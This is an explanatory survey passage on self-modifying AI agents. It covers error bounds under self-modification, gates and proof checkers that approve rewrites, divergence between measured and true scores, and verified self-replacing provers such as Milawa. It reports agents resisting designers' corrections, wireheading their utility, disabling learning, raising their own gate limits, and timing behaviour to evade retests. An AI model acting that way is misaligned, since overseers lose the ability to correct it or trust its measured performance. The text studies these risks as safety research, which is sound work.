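Goertzel's metagoals limit how far a program's goals can move, but we can't tell from them how much reward the program loses as a result. Models that measure lost reward separate two kinds of error. An agent may have slightly wrong information about the world or its goal, or it may have the right information and still choose an action slightly worse than the best one. Slightly wrong information reduces reward by at most a fixed amount at every date, but the loss from slightly bad choices can grow exponentially until the agent achieves nothing.

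### A perfect maximizer loses nothing

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) built the underlying model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, an agent chooses both what to do in the world and the policy it will use to choose its next action. A policy determines the agent's action from its history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far. The agent can keep its policy or switch to any other it can name, such as any computer program. The Gödel machine is one of their examples. Like Yudkowsky, they do not count learning within a fixed policy as self-modification.

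Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and each step's weight is the discount factor γ times that of the step before. An agent's total discounted utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.9.

Whether the freedom to self-modify does harm depends on how the agent evaluates its options. Everitt and colleagues compare three types:

- **A hedonistic agent** judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, so its best move is to adopt a function that always returns 1. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it make this change by typing a command. After that it has no reason to play well.
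- **An ignorant agent** uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on making the decisions. Every rewrite looks harmless to it, so it may disable itself by accident.
- **A realistic agent** uses its present utility function and allows for the fact that the new policy will make the later decisions.

Their main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy does exactly as well as the first would have done in the same situation. The proof goes version by version. A version that acts optimally rejects any successor that would act worse after some observation, because the agent's beliefs give every possible observation a positive probability, so the successor has strictly lower expected utility than the first policy. The next version is therefore optimal too. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already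 shown that an agent that insists on a strict gain will not modify itself. The newer theorem also covers ties, where the agent may rewrite itself but loses nothing by doing so.

"Loses nothing" here is judged by the agent's own beliefs and its first utility function. If that function is wrong, the agent will resist designers who try to correct it. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop learning what it should value, or to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

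### Four imperfections

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but drop the assumption that the agent is perfect. They study four imperfections:

- **Choice.** The agent is an ε-optimizer, so its choice falls short of the best available expected utility by at most ε.
- **Utility.** The agent's utility function differs from the correct one by at most ε at any step.
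- **Belief.** The agent's probability for any event in the next observation is wrong by at most ε.
- **Patience.** The agent's discount factor γ is smaller than the correct one, γ₀.

The loss at step t is the gap between the best value attainable from that step onward and the value the agent gets. Step t counts at full weight, so a loss of 0.5 at step 50 is as serious as a loss of 0.5 at step 1. The table gives the upper bound on this loss for each imperfection, with an example for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

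| Imperfection | Most the agent can lose from step t onward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Belief | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Patience | about (2γ₀^k − 1)/(1 − γ₀), where k = −1/log₂ γ | 87 out of 100, if γ₀ = 0.99 |

Only the limit for choice depends on the date.

In the patience formula, k is the number of steps after which the weight of the future falls by half, about 6.6 when γ = 0.9. (The paper's short version of the formula omits the minus sign in the exponent, but the exact version includes it.) In the worst case, the agent must choose between a utility of 1 for about seven steps and nothing afterward, or nothing for about seven steps and then 1 forever. With γ = 0.9 the two plans look equally good, so the agent may choose the short-lived reward. Under the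 correct factor of 0.99, it then loses 87 of a possible 100 in utility.

### Why errors in knowledge stay the same size

Suppose errors in the agent's knowledge shift its estimate of any plan's value by at most d. If the agent prefers plan A to the truly best plan, B, it may be overrating A by up to d and underrating B by up to d. A is therefore at most 2d worse than B.

If the utility error is 0.01 per step, the distortions add up to at most 0.01 · 10 = 0.1, so the agent loses at most 0.2. It can lose that much if it has two actions worth 1 and 0.98 and thinks both are worth 0.99, because it may then always take the worse one and lose 0.02 per step.

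A belief error of the same size causes a larger loss because it compounds within a single forecast. If the agent's predictions for the next step are off by 0.01, its forecast for t steps ahead can be off by 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is about 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.63 for 100. Discounting reduces the weight of distant forecasts and keeps the total loss below 1.65. An example from the proof comes close to this limit. A machine yields 1 per step until it breaks, and then nothing. One button is safe and the other has a 2 percent chance of breaking the machine with each press, but the agent believes both have a 1 percent chance. If it always presses the dangerous button, it loses about 1.53.

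Self-modification doesn't raise these limits. A perfect maximizer with wrong knowledge loses nothing by its own standard when it rewrites itself. Version 1,000 therefore uses that knowledge just as effectively as version 1 did, and the knowledge is no further from the truth.

The constant limit applies to the loss from a given date onward, but a running total without discounting still rises. An agent that loses 0.02 at every step has lost 20 after 1,000 steps. Losses add up in the same way in the example of the robot at the doorframe.

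Random errors in knowledge do less damage than the worst possible errors, but only by a constant factor. Tětek and colleagues construct environments in which each of the agent's utility values or probabilities is independently too high or too low by ε. With the same figures as before, the expected loss in these environments is 0.05 for utility errors and at least 0.11 for belief errors.

### Why errors in choice can grow exponentially

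The limit for choice follows from the agent's own discounting. Let δ be the loss from step t onward, averaged over the ways events might unfold. Seen from step 1, this loss has a weight of only γ^(t−1). Since the agent is an ε-optimizer at step 1, the discounted loss cannot exceed ε:

γ^(t−1) · δ ≤ ε, so δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

The loss also can't exceed the maximum possible, 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.03 at step 11, 1.9 at step 51 and 10 by step 67. It starts far below the limits for utility and belief errors, then passes the utility limit at step 30 and the belief limit at step 50. This is the multiplicative pattern, with a growth factor of 1/γ, or about 1.11, per step.

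Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the loss nearly reaches the limit at every step. An agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and each version hands control to a new one. With the same γ and ε, versions 1 to 66 take the action worth 1, and all later versions take the action worth 0. Valued at step 1, the loss from step 67 onward is 0.9⁶⁶ · 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. Valued at step 67, the same loss is 10.

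In slides from 2021, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". Discounting is a problem if the designers care about step 67 as much as step 1 and discount only for convenience, perhaps because calculating the long-term future is intractable. If they really do care less about later steps, it is not a problem, because the loss by their standard never exceeds 0.01.

Better optimization alone does little to delay the total loss. Making ε ten times smaller postpones it by only about 22 steps. To keep the limit below 1 at step one million, ε would have to be less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. A more patient agent lasts longer. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit does not reach its maximum, now 100, until step 918. But patience also increases the possible loss from errors of belief, because distant forecasts count for more. With γ = 0.99, an agent with a belief error of 0.01 can lose up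 to 99.5 of the 100, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent with all four imperfections can lose at most the sum of the four limits, and note that adjusting its discount factor can sometimes improve this guarantee.

Schmidhuber's usual utility function has no discounting and ends at step T. With γ = 1, the derivation gives δ ≤ ε at every date, so the exponential growth disappears. But the requirement is much harder to meet, because the machine's decisions over its whole life must together fall short by no more than ε. Tětek and colleagues leave the undiscounted case with a finite life to future research.

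### Keeping every version near-optimal

The exponential formula assumes only that the agent is an ε-optimizer at step 1. If the version in charge at a later date still meets this standard, the loss at that date is also at most ε. Let h be the history so far, π₁ the first policy and πₜ the current one, and let Q(h, π) be the expected utility from h onward if π makes the next choice. Then

Q(h, πₜ) ≥ (the best available value of Q at h) − ε ≥ Q(h, π₁) − ε

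The first inequality is the definition of an ε-optimizer, and the second holds because π₁ can't do better than the best available policy. Putting the first policy back in charge would therefore gain at most ε. (The inequality printed in the paper limits the opposite difference, how much worse π₁ could be than πₜ, and it requires π₁ to be near-optimal at h.)

In the example with 66 good versions, version 2 already fails the standard. Measured from step 2, the loss from the coming failure is 0.0106, slightly more than the tolerance, and the excess grows at every later step. The guarantee therefore fails almost immediately, although the agent behaves perfectly for another 65 steps.

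A program that never modifies itself can fail in the same way. It might be written to take the good action for 66 steps and the bad one from then on, and it would also be an ε-optimizer at step 1. The paper's contrast between agents that can and cannot modify themselves therefore depends on assuming that a fixed program chooses equally well at every step. That assumption is reasonable for many fixed programs, but much less so for a program that can replace the part of itself that makes the choices.

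### A lax checker as an error in choice

The distinction that Tětek and colleagues draw may also apply to errors in a Gödel machine, though they do not discuss proof checkers. A slightly false axiom about the world resembles an error in knowledge, because the machine reasons correctly from wrong information. A lax checker resembles an error in choice, because the machine accepts a rewrite that its axioms do not support, even if they are all true. If this interpretation is right, small faults in the checker are more dangerous over a long chain than equally small faults in the axioms about the world.

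Suppose the checker accepts any rewrite whose expected utility is within 0.01 of the best available. At step 1, it accepts one that works perfectly through step 66 and then stops working. If the rewrite leaves the checker unchanged, the same flaw exceeds the tolerance at step 2, and the machine has 65 steps to find and install a repair. If the rewrite also replaces the checker, the machine may have nothing left that would reject the flaw.

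The accumulated error also depends on what the checker compares each rewrite with. Suppose it allows each rewrite to be up to 0.01 worse than the previous version, instead of 0.01 worse than the best available. A rewrite that lowers utility by 0.001 per step then passes, because its total loss is 0.001 · 10 = 0.01. After 100 such rewrites, the machine loses 0.1 per step, or 1 in total from then on, even though the checker has never changed.

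The interpretation is limited to small errors. The formula for choice covers only faults that reduce value by at most ε, as judged from step 1, whereas a bug that makes the checker accept any proof can destroy all the value at once. The formula for belief covers slightly wrong probabilities but not a false axiom in logic, which can make every statement provable.

### How much the assumptions matter

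The exponential formula is a worst-case limit. The agent in the example fails as early as its tolerance allows, and nothing suggests that an ordinary program would time its mistakes so badly. Tětek and colleagues analyze random errors in utility and belief but not in choice. They suspect that other realistic models of imperfect choice would show similar growth, but they haven't proved it. The results therefore establish that being near-optimal at the start does not guarantee good performance later, but they don't establish that performance will collapse.

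The limit for choice is also an average over possible histories, so it allows a total loss early on if the chance is small enough. In a rough version of one of their examples, the agent has a 0.001 chance, after the first step, of making an observation that leads it to switch to a policy that earns nothing from then on. Seen from step 1, the loss is 9 with probability 0.001, an average of 0.009, so the agent still counts as an ε-optimizer. A small error in choice can thus be a small risk of fatal failure, as in the probability argument for proof.

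Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing how imprecise its choices are would necessarily help an agent be more careful, because its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same error.

The model also has no human operators who could repair the agent. For example, restoring the first version every ten steps would restart the growth from 0.01 each time, if that version was still near-optimal in the new situation. But operators may not notice the problem while behavior is still perfect, and a later version with different goals might resist the repair. If the utility function is wrong, even the first version would resist, so the loss from a utility error stays constant partly because the agent prevents anyone from removing the error.

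Both papers also assume that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification. Designers could add a penalty, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it would be hard to write one that still allowed useful rewrites, such as those that only save computing time. Discounting also weakens the penalty for later rewrites. A penalty of 0.02 for a rewrite at step 1 exceeds the tolerance of 0.01, but the same penalty at step 8 counts for less than 0.01 when discounted to step 1. An agent that is near-optimal only at the start may therefore plan to rewrite itself at step 8 despite the penalty.

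The model also assumes that rewrites have no direct effect on the environment and that the agent can make any rewrite at any time. A real machine spends time and energy on each rewrite and can make only the rewrites it finds. Limits on what it can rewrite may slow the deterioration, but Tětek and colleagues argue that a capable agent might, over a long period, turn a limited ability to rewrite itself into an almost unlimited one.

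### When the knowledge itself changes

The limits for errors in knowledge stay constant only if the agent's beliefs and utility function stay the same distance from the truth. A perfect maximizer makes only harmless changes to its utility function, but an agent that makes errors in choice may make harmful ones. A hardware fault can also change any agent's utility function.

Suppose each rewrite moves the utility function by up to 0.01, and each successor treats its new function as correct. After n rewrites, the function may be up to 0.01·n away from the original, so the limit on the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.2·n. After 50 rewrites the limit reaches 10, which is too large to guarantee anything. If each rewrite instead moves the probabilities by up to 0.01, the guarantee is lost after only 12 rewrites. In both cases the error in knowledge grows additively, which is enough to stop the limit on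 the loss from staying constant.

These figures assume that all the changes push in the same direction. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a 2026 taxonomy of risks, gives a reason they might. An agent may write an inaccurate summary and build reusable skills on it, and the apparent success of those skills then reinforces the original mistake. If the agent revises its evaluator using outputs that the evaluator selected earlier, the evaluator's blind spots may also get worse.

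*SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding self-improving systems, tries to calculate how fast such drift grows. It assumes that changes in quality from one cycle to the next are roughly independent, and that each cycle's drift is at most a constant times the change in quality. Its proof sketch concludes that expected drift grows at most linearly with the number of cycles, and at most with the square root of that number if the changes in quality average zero. The sketch supports only the linear limit, because it adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so gains and losses do not cancel. If quality moves up or down by 0.01 in each cycle, the sizes add up to 1 after 100 cycles, while square-root growth would give about 0.1.

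A program may also rewrite how it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies an agent that can change the family of prediction rules it chooses from when it learns. A family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples for which it contains a rule to fit every possible labeling. If the agent's utility function rewards both capacity and a good fit to existing data, the agent can keep approving larger families without ever fitting that data worse. In this model, a guarantee of learning that holds for every source of data exists if and only if the capacity the agent can reach has a finite upper limit. Without that limit, a series of approved improvements can remove the guarantee that the agent will learn from new evidence, and with it a way to correct its beliefs.

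*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) advises rechecking the guarantees whenever the mechanism that selects successors changes, and treats it as an open question whether they persist over long sequences of updates. Checking each update separately may not be enough, because *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that an agent's score on a time-limited test can rise at every update while its true score falls.

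## Improvements that pass every check while the real objective falls

A program can judge a rewrite only by a score that it can measure or reason about. Its designers usually care about something broader, such as how well the program handles any task, however long the task takes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues study what happens when the two differ. They call any procedure that accepts or rejects proposed rewrites a "gate", which includes both the Gödel machine's checker and an ordinary set of tests.

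### Why no gate accepts exactly the real improvements

Let J(p) be the true score of a program p. In the simplest case, J(p) is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it replaces p with q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it does so whenever J(q) > J(p).

Theorem 1 states that no gate that always reaches a decision is both. Suppose there were one, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Now consider a candidate q that works as follows:

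1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

A candidate program q can refer to its own code, as the Gödel machine's initial code does, so its score can depend on whether the gate accepts it. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

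The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Randomizing the gate does not help. If it erred with probability at most ⅓, a deterministic program could try every sequence of coin flips, take the majority verdict and always be right, which Theorem 1 rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Theorem 2 extends the result to a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals.

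These worst-case results concern a single decision and do not imply that errors build up. A gate can stay sound by rejecting q, though it then misses one improvement. The theorems also do not cover a gate that consults a person.

### What a time limit restores

Theorem 3 shows that both properties hold for a more modest score, one with a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate receives a finite list of proposals, runs each one for at most T steps, and picks the first that scores higher than the current program. If the list contains an improvement in J_T, the gate picks one, and it never picks a program that isn't an improvement. The self-referring candidate now fails because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so it scores 0. The proof assistant Lean has checked all three theorems.

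### Five accepted updates that halve the true score

Self-modifications chosen correctly by J_T can still greatly lower J. Proposition 2 shows this with a score that counts how many tasks a program solves. With ten tasks, version i solves the first i immediately and fails the last i. On the 10 − 2i tasks in between, it waits T + 1 steps and then gives the right answer, too late for the test to count it.

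| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and ruins another slow task. The measured score rises every time, so the gate is working correctly, and nobody is trying to deceive it.

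Each update in this chain lowers the true score by one point, but the gate would also have allowed a much larger loss. A first update that solved one task quickly and failed the other nine would have raised the measured score from 0 to 1 and cut the true score from 10 to 1. The true score can never fall below the measured one, however, because every task solved in time also counts as solved. If later updates raised the measured score to 10, the true score would therefore return to 10. This lower bound doesn't hold when the true objective includes harms that the test does not measure.

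### Proofs about an incomplete goal

Requiring proofs would not have prevented the loss. If a program's utility function counts only answers that arrive in time, the program could validly prove, from true axioms about the world, that each of the five updates raises its utility. The robot could likewise prove that each extra bump into the doorframe raises its utility.

A perfect maximizer's loss from an error in its utility function still has a constant limit. That limit guarantees nothing here, because version 0's measured and true scores already differ by 10 points, which is the full range of the score.

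A gap can be that large even if the utility function is almost entirely right. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a program that controls two railway switches. Humans value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The program's values match for the first three, but it values the crash at 1. One way to model its influence is to give each outcome x a probability proportional to

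p(x) · e^(k·g(x))

where p(x) is the starting probability, g(x) is the program's value for the outcome and k is its optimizing power. If the outcomes start out equally likely, the expected values are:

| Optimizing power k | By the program's values | By human values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The error in the utility function is the same in every row. The loss grows because self-improvement makes the program better at pursuing that function. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where humans value some outcomes more than others but consider none perfect, a single wrongly valued outcome can be enough to cause this.

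The part that a score leaves out may also grow as a program rewrites itself. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that each tool an agent uses, and each pair of interacting tools, adds something to evaluate. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 things to evaluate and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five things per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Their model predicts that an optimized agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits. The gap grows if designers expand the evaluation more slowly than the number of pairs increases, as the paper assumes, which seems plausible for a program that builds its own tools.

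### What a gate that requires proofs misses

A gate that requires a proof of J(q) > J(p) is sound for J if its axioms are true, but it cannot be complete. Let p be a program that searches for a contradiction in the gate's axioms and outputs 1 if it finds one. The axioms are consistent, so p never halts and scores 0. Replacing p with a program that outputs 1 would raise the score. But proving this from the gate's axioms would require proving that p never finds a contradiction, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

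Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. By going through all possible proofs, a program could list every replacement the gate would ever accept. But no program can list all the real improvements, since that would require recognizing every program that runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many, adding those to the first list would produce a complete list of real improvements, which no program can do.

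Schmidhuber's relaxed rule requires only a proof that a change does no harm. It would accept the replacement for p, because no program can score above 1. But when the score counts several tasks, the relaxed rule also misses infinitely many improvements, because it requires a proof that the old program fails enough of the tasks.

Missing improvements slows a chain of rewrites but doesn't damage it, and gates that don't use proofs may have to miss even more. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies gates that classify rewrites as safe or unsafe from features that the two groups partly share. Suppose the probabilities of accepting an unsafe rewrite can add up to at most 1 over a million proposals. If the two groups' averages are one standard deviation apart, the best classifier accepts only about 87 safe rewrites out of a million,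 while a gate that can prove half of them safe accepts about 500,000. The difference depends heavily on how distinct the groups are. At three standard deviations, the classifier accepts about 40,000 by the same formula. The proving gate also eliminates risk only for the property it proves.

### Testing again with more time

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short time limit for ordinary updates and occasionally retesting with a longer one. In the ten-task example, a limit slightly above T + 1 steps would reveal the true scores of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The designers would need to keep copies of old versions so that they could compare the latest version's score of 5 with version 0's score, recognize the loss, and undo the damage.

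Some other checks would miss the problem. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends reporting how often updates break tasks that the agent previously solved. On the timed test this rate would stay at zero, because each version keeps all the fast solutions of the one before. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate that limits the expected share of harmful updates among those it accepts over many rounds, allowing for lucky results and repeated use of the same test tasks. In their experiments, an average of 3 percent of accepted updates made the agent worse, compared with 46 percent for a gate that accepted any higher score. But the measured gains in the ten-task example are not due to chance, so with enough test data this gate would accept them too.

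The same chain can get past a longer time limit T′ with a delay of T′ + 1 steps, and no computable limit is long enough for every program. Retesting does more to limit how long a loss lasts than how large it gets, since a single update can destroy nine of the ten points. Running the test for longer will not reveal a kind of harm that the test leaves out.

It is also unknown how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the retest schedule. A program that can predict a longer test at every tenth version could favor fast answers in between and restore the slow ones before each long test. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes an outside audit that compares the old and new versions while hiding both the test problems and the scores from the agent. This makes adaptation harder, but the agent can still learn something from which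 updates are accepted.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which people can use a related remedy, which is to replace a robot's goal at regular intervals. In the paper's model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but can list only some of them in the goal. In the worst case, the human does best to switch the robot off immediately, because it might sacrifice a huge amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. But human utility rises if the robot wastes no resources, the goal always lists the attributes that matter most at the margin, and the robot changes the world little enough between replacements.

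Roughly, the robot's top speed multiplied by the time between corrections must stay below some safe distance. A program that doubled its speed with every rewrite would therefore need corrections twice as often after each rewrite. The human must also be able to observe the attributes that the goal omits, and the robot must not obstruct the corrections, although a perfect maximizer with the wrong goal has a reason to obstruct them.

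### Keeping the ability to learn

The prospects are better if the gate measures the right quantity and errs only because it has limited data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* gives a rule for this case. Let R(h) be the true error rate of a prediction rule h, and R̂(h) its error rate on n held-out examples. The gate replaces h_old with h_new only if two conditions hold:

- The measured error falls by a clear margin: R̂(h_new) ≤ R̂(h_old) − (2ε + τ).
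- The new family of rules lies within a larger family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. The margin ε is large enough that, with high probability, R̂ is within ε of R for every rule in the larger family at once. It shrinks roughly in proportion to √(K/n) as the number of examples grows. Then

R(h_new) ≤ R̂(h_new) + ε ≤ R̂(h_old) − ε − τ ≤ R(h_old) − τ

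Every accepted rewrite therefore lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.30, the best attainable rate is 0.10 and τ is 0.01, the gate can accept at most 20 rewrites. The chance that the guarantee fails does not grow with the number of rewrites, because the guarantee for each one depends on the same event, that the held-out examples are representative. This event plays the same role in the statistical argument as a premise shared by all the proofs in a chain.

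The cap has to apply to all the families the program could ever reach, taken together. Capping each family separately is not enough, because a program that can move among infinitely many single-rule families, each with capacity 0, may still be able to fit any data. In that case, no amount of data guarantees that it learns.

The guarantee assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, which may not hold for a program whose rewrites change the situations it meets. It also assumes that the gate stays intact, but a program that can edit the gate may do better by its own utility function if it raises the cap. The paper suggests making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the cap. The last option needs another gate to check those changes, and the paper leaves open how to end that regress.

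## Verified software that replaces its own checker, and where verified software has failed

The theorem prover Milawa starts with a very simple proof checker and replaces it ten times, each time with a more powerful one. Before each replacement, it requires a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the original could also have proved, and it needs no further approval step.

### Ten replacements in Milawa

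Milawa's original checker, Level 1, accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. Davis (2009), in *A self-verifying theorem prover*, made it simple enough for people to judge its soundness by reading it, but this makes proofs very long. For example, to get from "A or B" to "B or A", Level 1 needs an extra line, "not-A or A", and a rule that combines the two lines, while Level 2 does this in one step.

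Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how a replacement works:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic and proves that it always halts.
2. The user writes a proof of the *fidelity claim*: for every x that the new checker accepts as a proof, there is a proof p that Level 1 accepts and that has the same conclusion as x.
3. The checker currently in charge checks this proof.
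4. A command named "switch" puts the new checker in charge.

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the computer runs a program. Milawa creates both from the same definition, so a proof about the function also applies to the program.

Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, later levels add case splitting and rewriting, and Level 11 can apply a whole proof strategy as a single step. Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one moderately difficult theorem, whose proof took almost nine hours to check at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. They could not construct the proof at Level 1, even using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. They also found it impractical to verify the most advanced methods directly from Level 1, so they needed the intermediate levels. The proofs for the whole chain contain 13,563 theorems and fill 8.4 gigabytes.

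### Why logical errors do not grow

If the fidelity claims are true, no later level can prove anything that Level 1 could not. A false axiom would therefore have the same consequences at every level, as in a chain that keeps its axioms unchanged. Each claim also compares a new checker with Level 1 rather than with the previous one, so small losses cannot build up across levels.

Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the fidelity claim is only that whatever the new checker accepts has a Level 1 proof, not that it is true. A system can often prove such a claim without proving its own reflection principle.

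However, a system with false axioms might prove a false fidelity claim. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is again an example. This system is consistent, but it proves that every sentence is provable in the system. Milawa's rule could therefore allow a single switch to a checker that accepts everything, including 0 = 1. The rule keeps errors constant only if the original axioms are Σ₁-sound, because the fidelity claim implies that a search for a Level 1 proof will succeed.

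Davis and Myreen dealt with this risk by using another theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic yields only true statements. They also proved that Milawa's kernel, the 1,700 lines of code that contain Level 1 and the switch command, follows that logic. They then wrote and verified the software that runs the kernel, about 8,200 machine instructions for ordinary x86 processors. Their main theorem is that, whatever the input, the machine either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. The theorem also covers the replacement checkers, which the machine compiles while running.

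This work uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other meant the kernel accepted definitions with malformed lists of inputs. Davis and Myreen saw no way to use either bug to prove a falsehood. Both bugs also appear in the text of Davis's dissertation, and many careful readers had missed them, so reading alone was not a reliable check even for code this simple.

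### What Milawa still assumes

The main theorem depends on several things that Davis and Myreen did not prove:

- HOL4 is correct, and so are the software and hardware on which they ran it.
- Their model of the x86 processor matches real processors.
- The operating system handles input and output correctly and keeps other programs from interfering.
- About 400 lines of unverified start-up code work.
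- The formal definitions, such as the definition of truth for Milawa's logic, mean what the designers intended.

All eleven levels share these assumptions and no replacement adds another, so in the earlier calculation for shared and added premises, Milawa has only the shared ones.

Milawa can safely replace its own checker partly because its task is so narrow. Its axioms describe whole numbers, symbols and pairs, so no sensor reading can contradict them. It has no utility function, and people planned all ten replacements. It therefore does not test how a program would choose rewrites that affect the world.

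The same problem applies to HOL4 itself. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues used HOL4 to verify the rules of a closely related prover, HOL Light, and a version of its kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software. They proved that the rules' conclusions hold in every model where the premises hold. This would be true even if the axioms had no model, so it does not prove the axioms consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules out a full consistency proof inside higher-order logic, so they proved the consistency of a weaker version, without the axiom that an infinite set exists.

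### An operating system that approves its successors

Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL4 to work out how a program could replace its checker with one that proves more. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install any new version of itself that comes with a suitable proof. If the part that approves updates never changed, it would be enough to prove once that this part is trustworthy, but they wanted updates to be able to change it too.

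Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is the size of an uncountable set too large to build from smaller sets, either by collecting all the subsets of one or by merging fewer than that many of them. The argument for the first version, v₀, has four steps:

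1. V₀ installs a new version v only with a proof that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v).
2. Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection theorem turns the existence of this proof into a conclusion about v: for every t, L(t+1) implies Safe(t, v).
3. If v₀ is safe until its first update, and every version it can install is safe for t updates, then v₀ is safe for t+1 updates.
4. Therefore L(t+1) implies Safe(t+1, v₀).

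Reflection requires one more cardinal, but the successor has to be safe for one fewer update, so the two changes cancel out. The conclusion for v₀ has the same form as the condition that v had to meet in step 1, so a later version can use the same argument to approve its own successors. Fallenstein's number κ plays a similar role and also decreases by one with each successor.

Proving that v₀ is safe for any number of updates requires assuming L(t) for every t. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that even one such cardinal exists. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, would provide all the cardinals needed, and that set theorists often work with it.

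L(1,000) implies L(999), and so on down, so the assumptions are not independent. A longer chain needs a stronger assumption, but there is not a separate risk at each update. If L(10) were true and L(11) false, the argument would still establish safety for ten updates.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection theorem, with "Safe" as a placeholder for almost any property, but did not build the operating system. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the work ran into difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important came from polymorphism, which lets a statement in higher-order logic apply to many types of object at once. The planned next step was to build toy agents that use this kind of reflective reasoning.

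### Should a new checker be conservative or sound?

Milawa requires a new checker to be conservative, meaning that it proves only what the old checker could. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest requiring it to be sound instead, meaning that everything it accepts is true, even if the old checker couldn't have proved it.

Under Milawa's rule, a program can become much faster but can never adopt stronger axioms. For example, it could not switch to a checker that proves Milawa's own logic consistent. The soundness rule would allow this switch, but the program could prove the new checker sound only with an assumption beyond its present axioms, such as the large cardinals.

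The soundness rule still limits how far errors can spread. Suppose the old system has proved that everything the new checker accepts is true. For any particular proof, the old system can calculate that the new checker accepts it and conclude that the theorem is true. Every theorem of the new checker therefore follows from the old axioms together with the extra assumption. The new checker can accept a false theorem only if the old axioms or the assumption are false, in which case it may accept any falsehood that they imply together.

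If a program only needs to check proofs faster, its designers have good reason to prefer the conservative rule, because it relies on fewer assumptions. Neither rule corrects a false axiom about the world or a badly chosen goal.

### Where verified distributed systems failed

Milawa's remaining assumptions concern the software and hardware around the proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined how such assumptions hold up in practice. They studied three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Over more than eight months they read the code, wrote test cases and simulated faulty networks and disks. They found 16 bugs:

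| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
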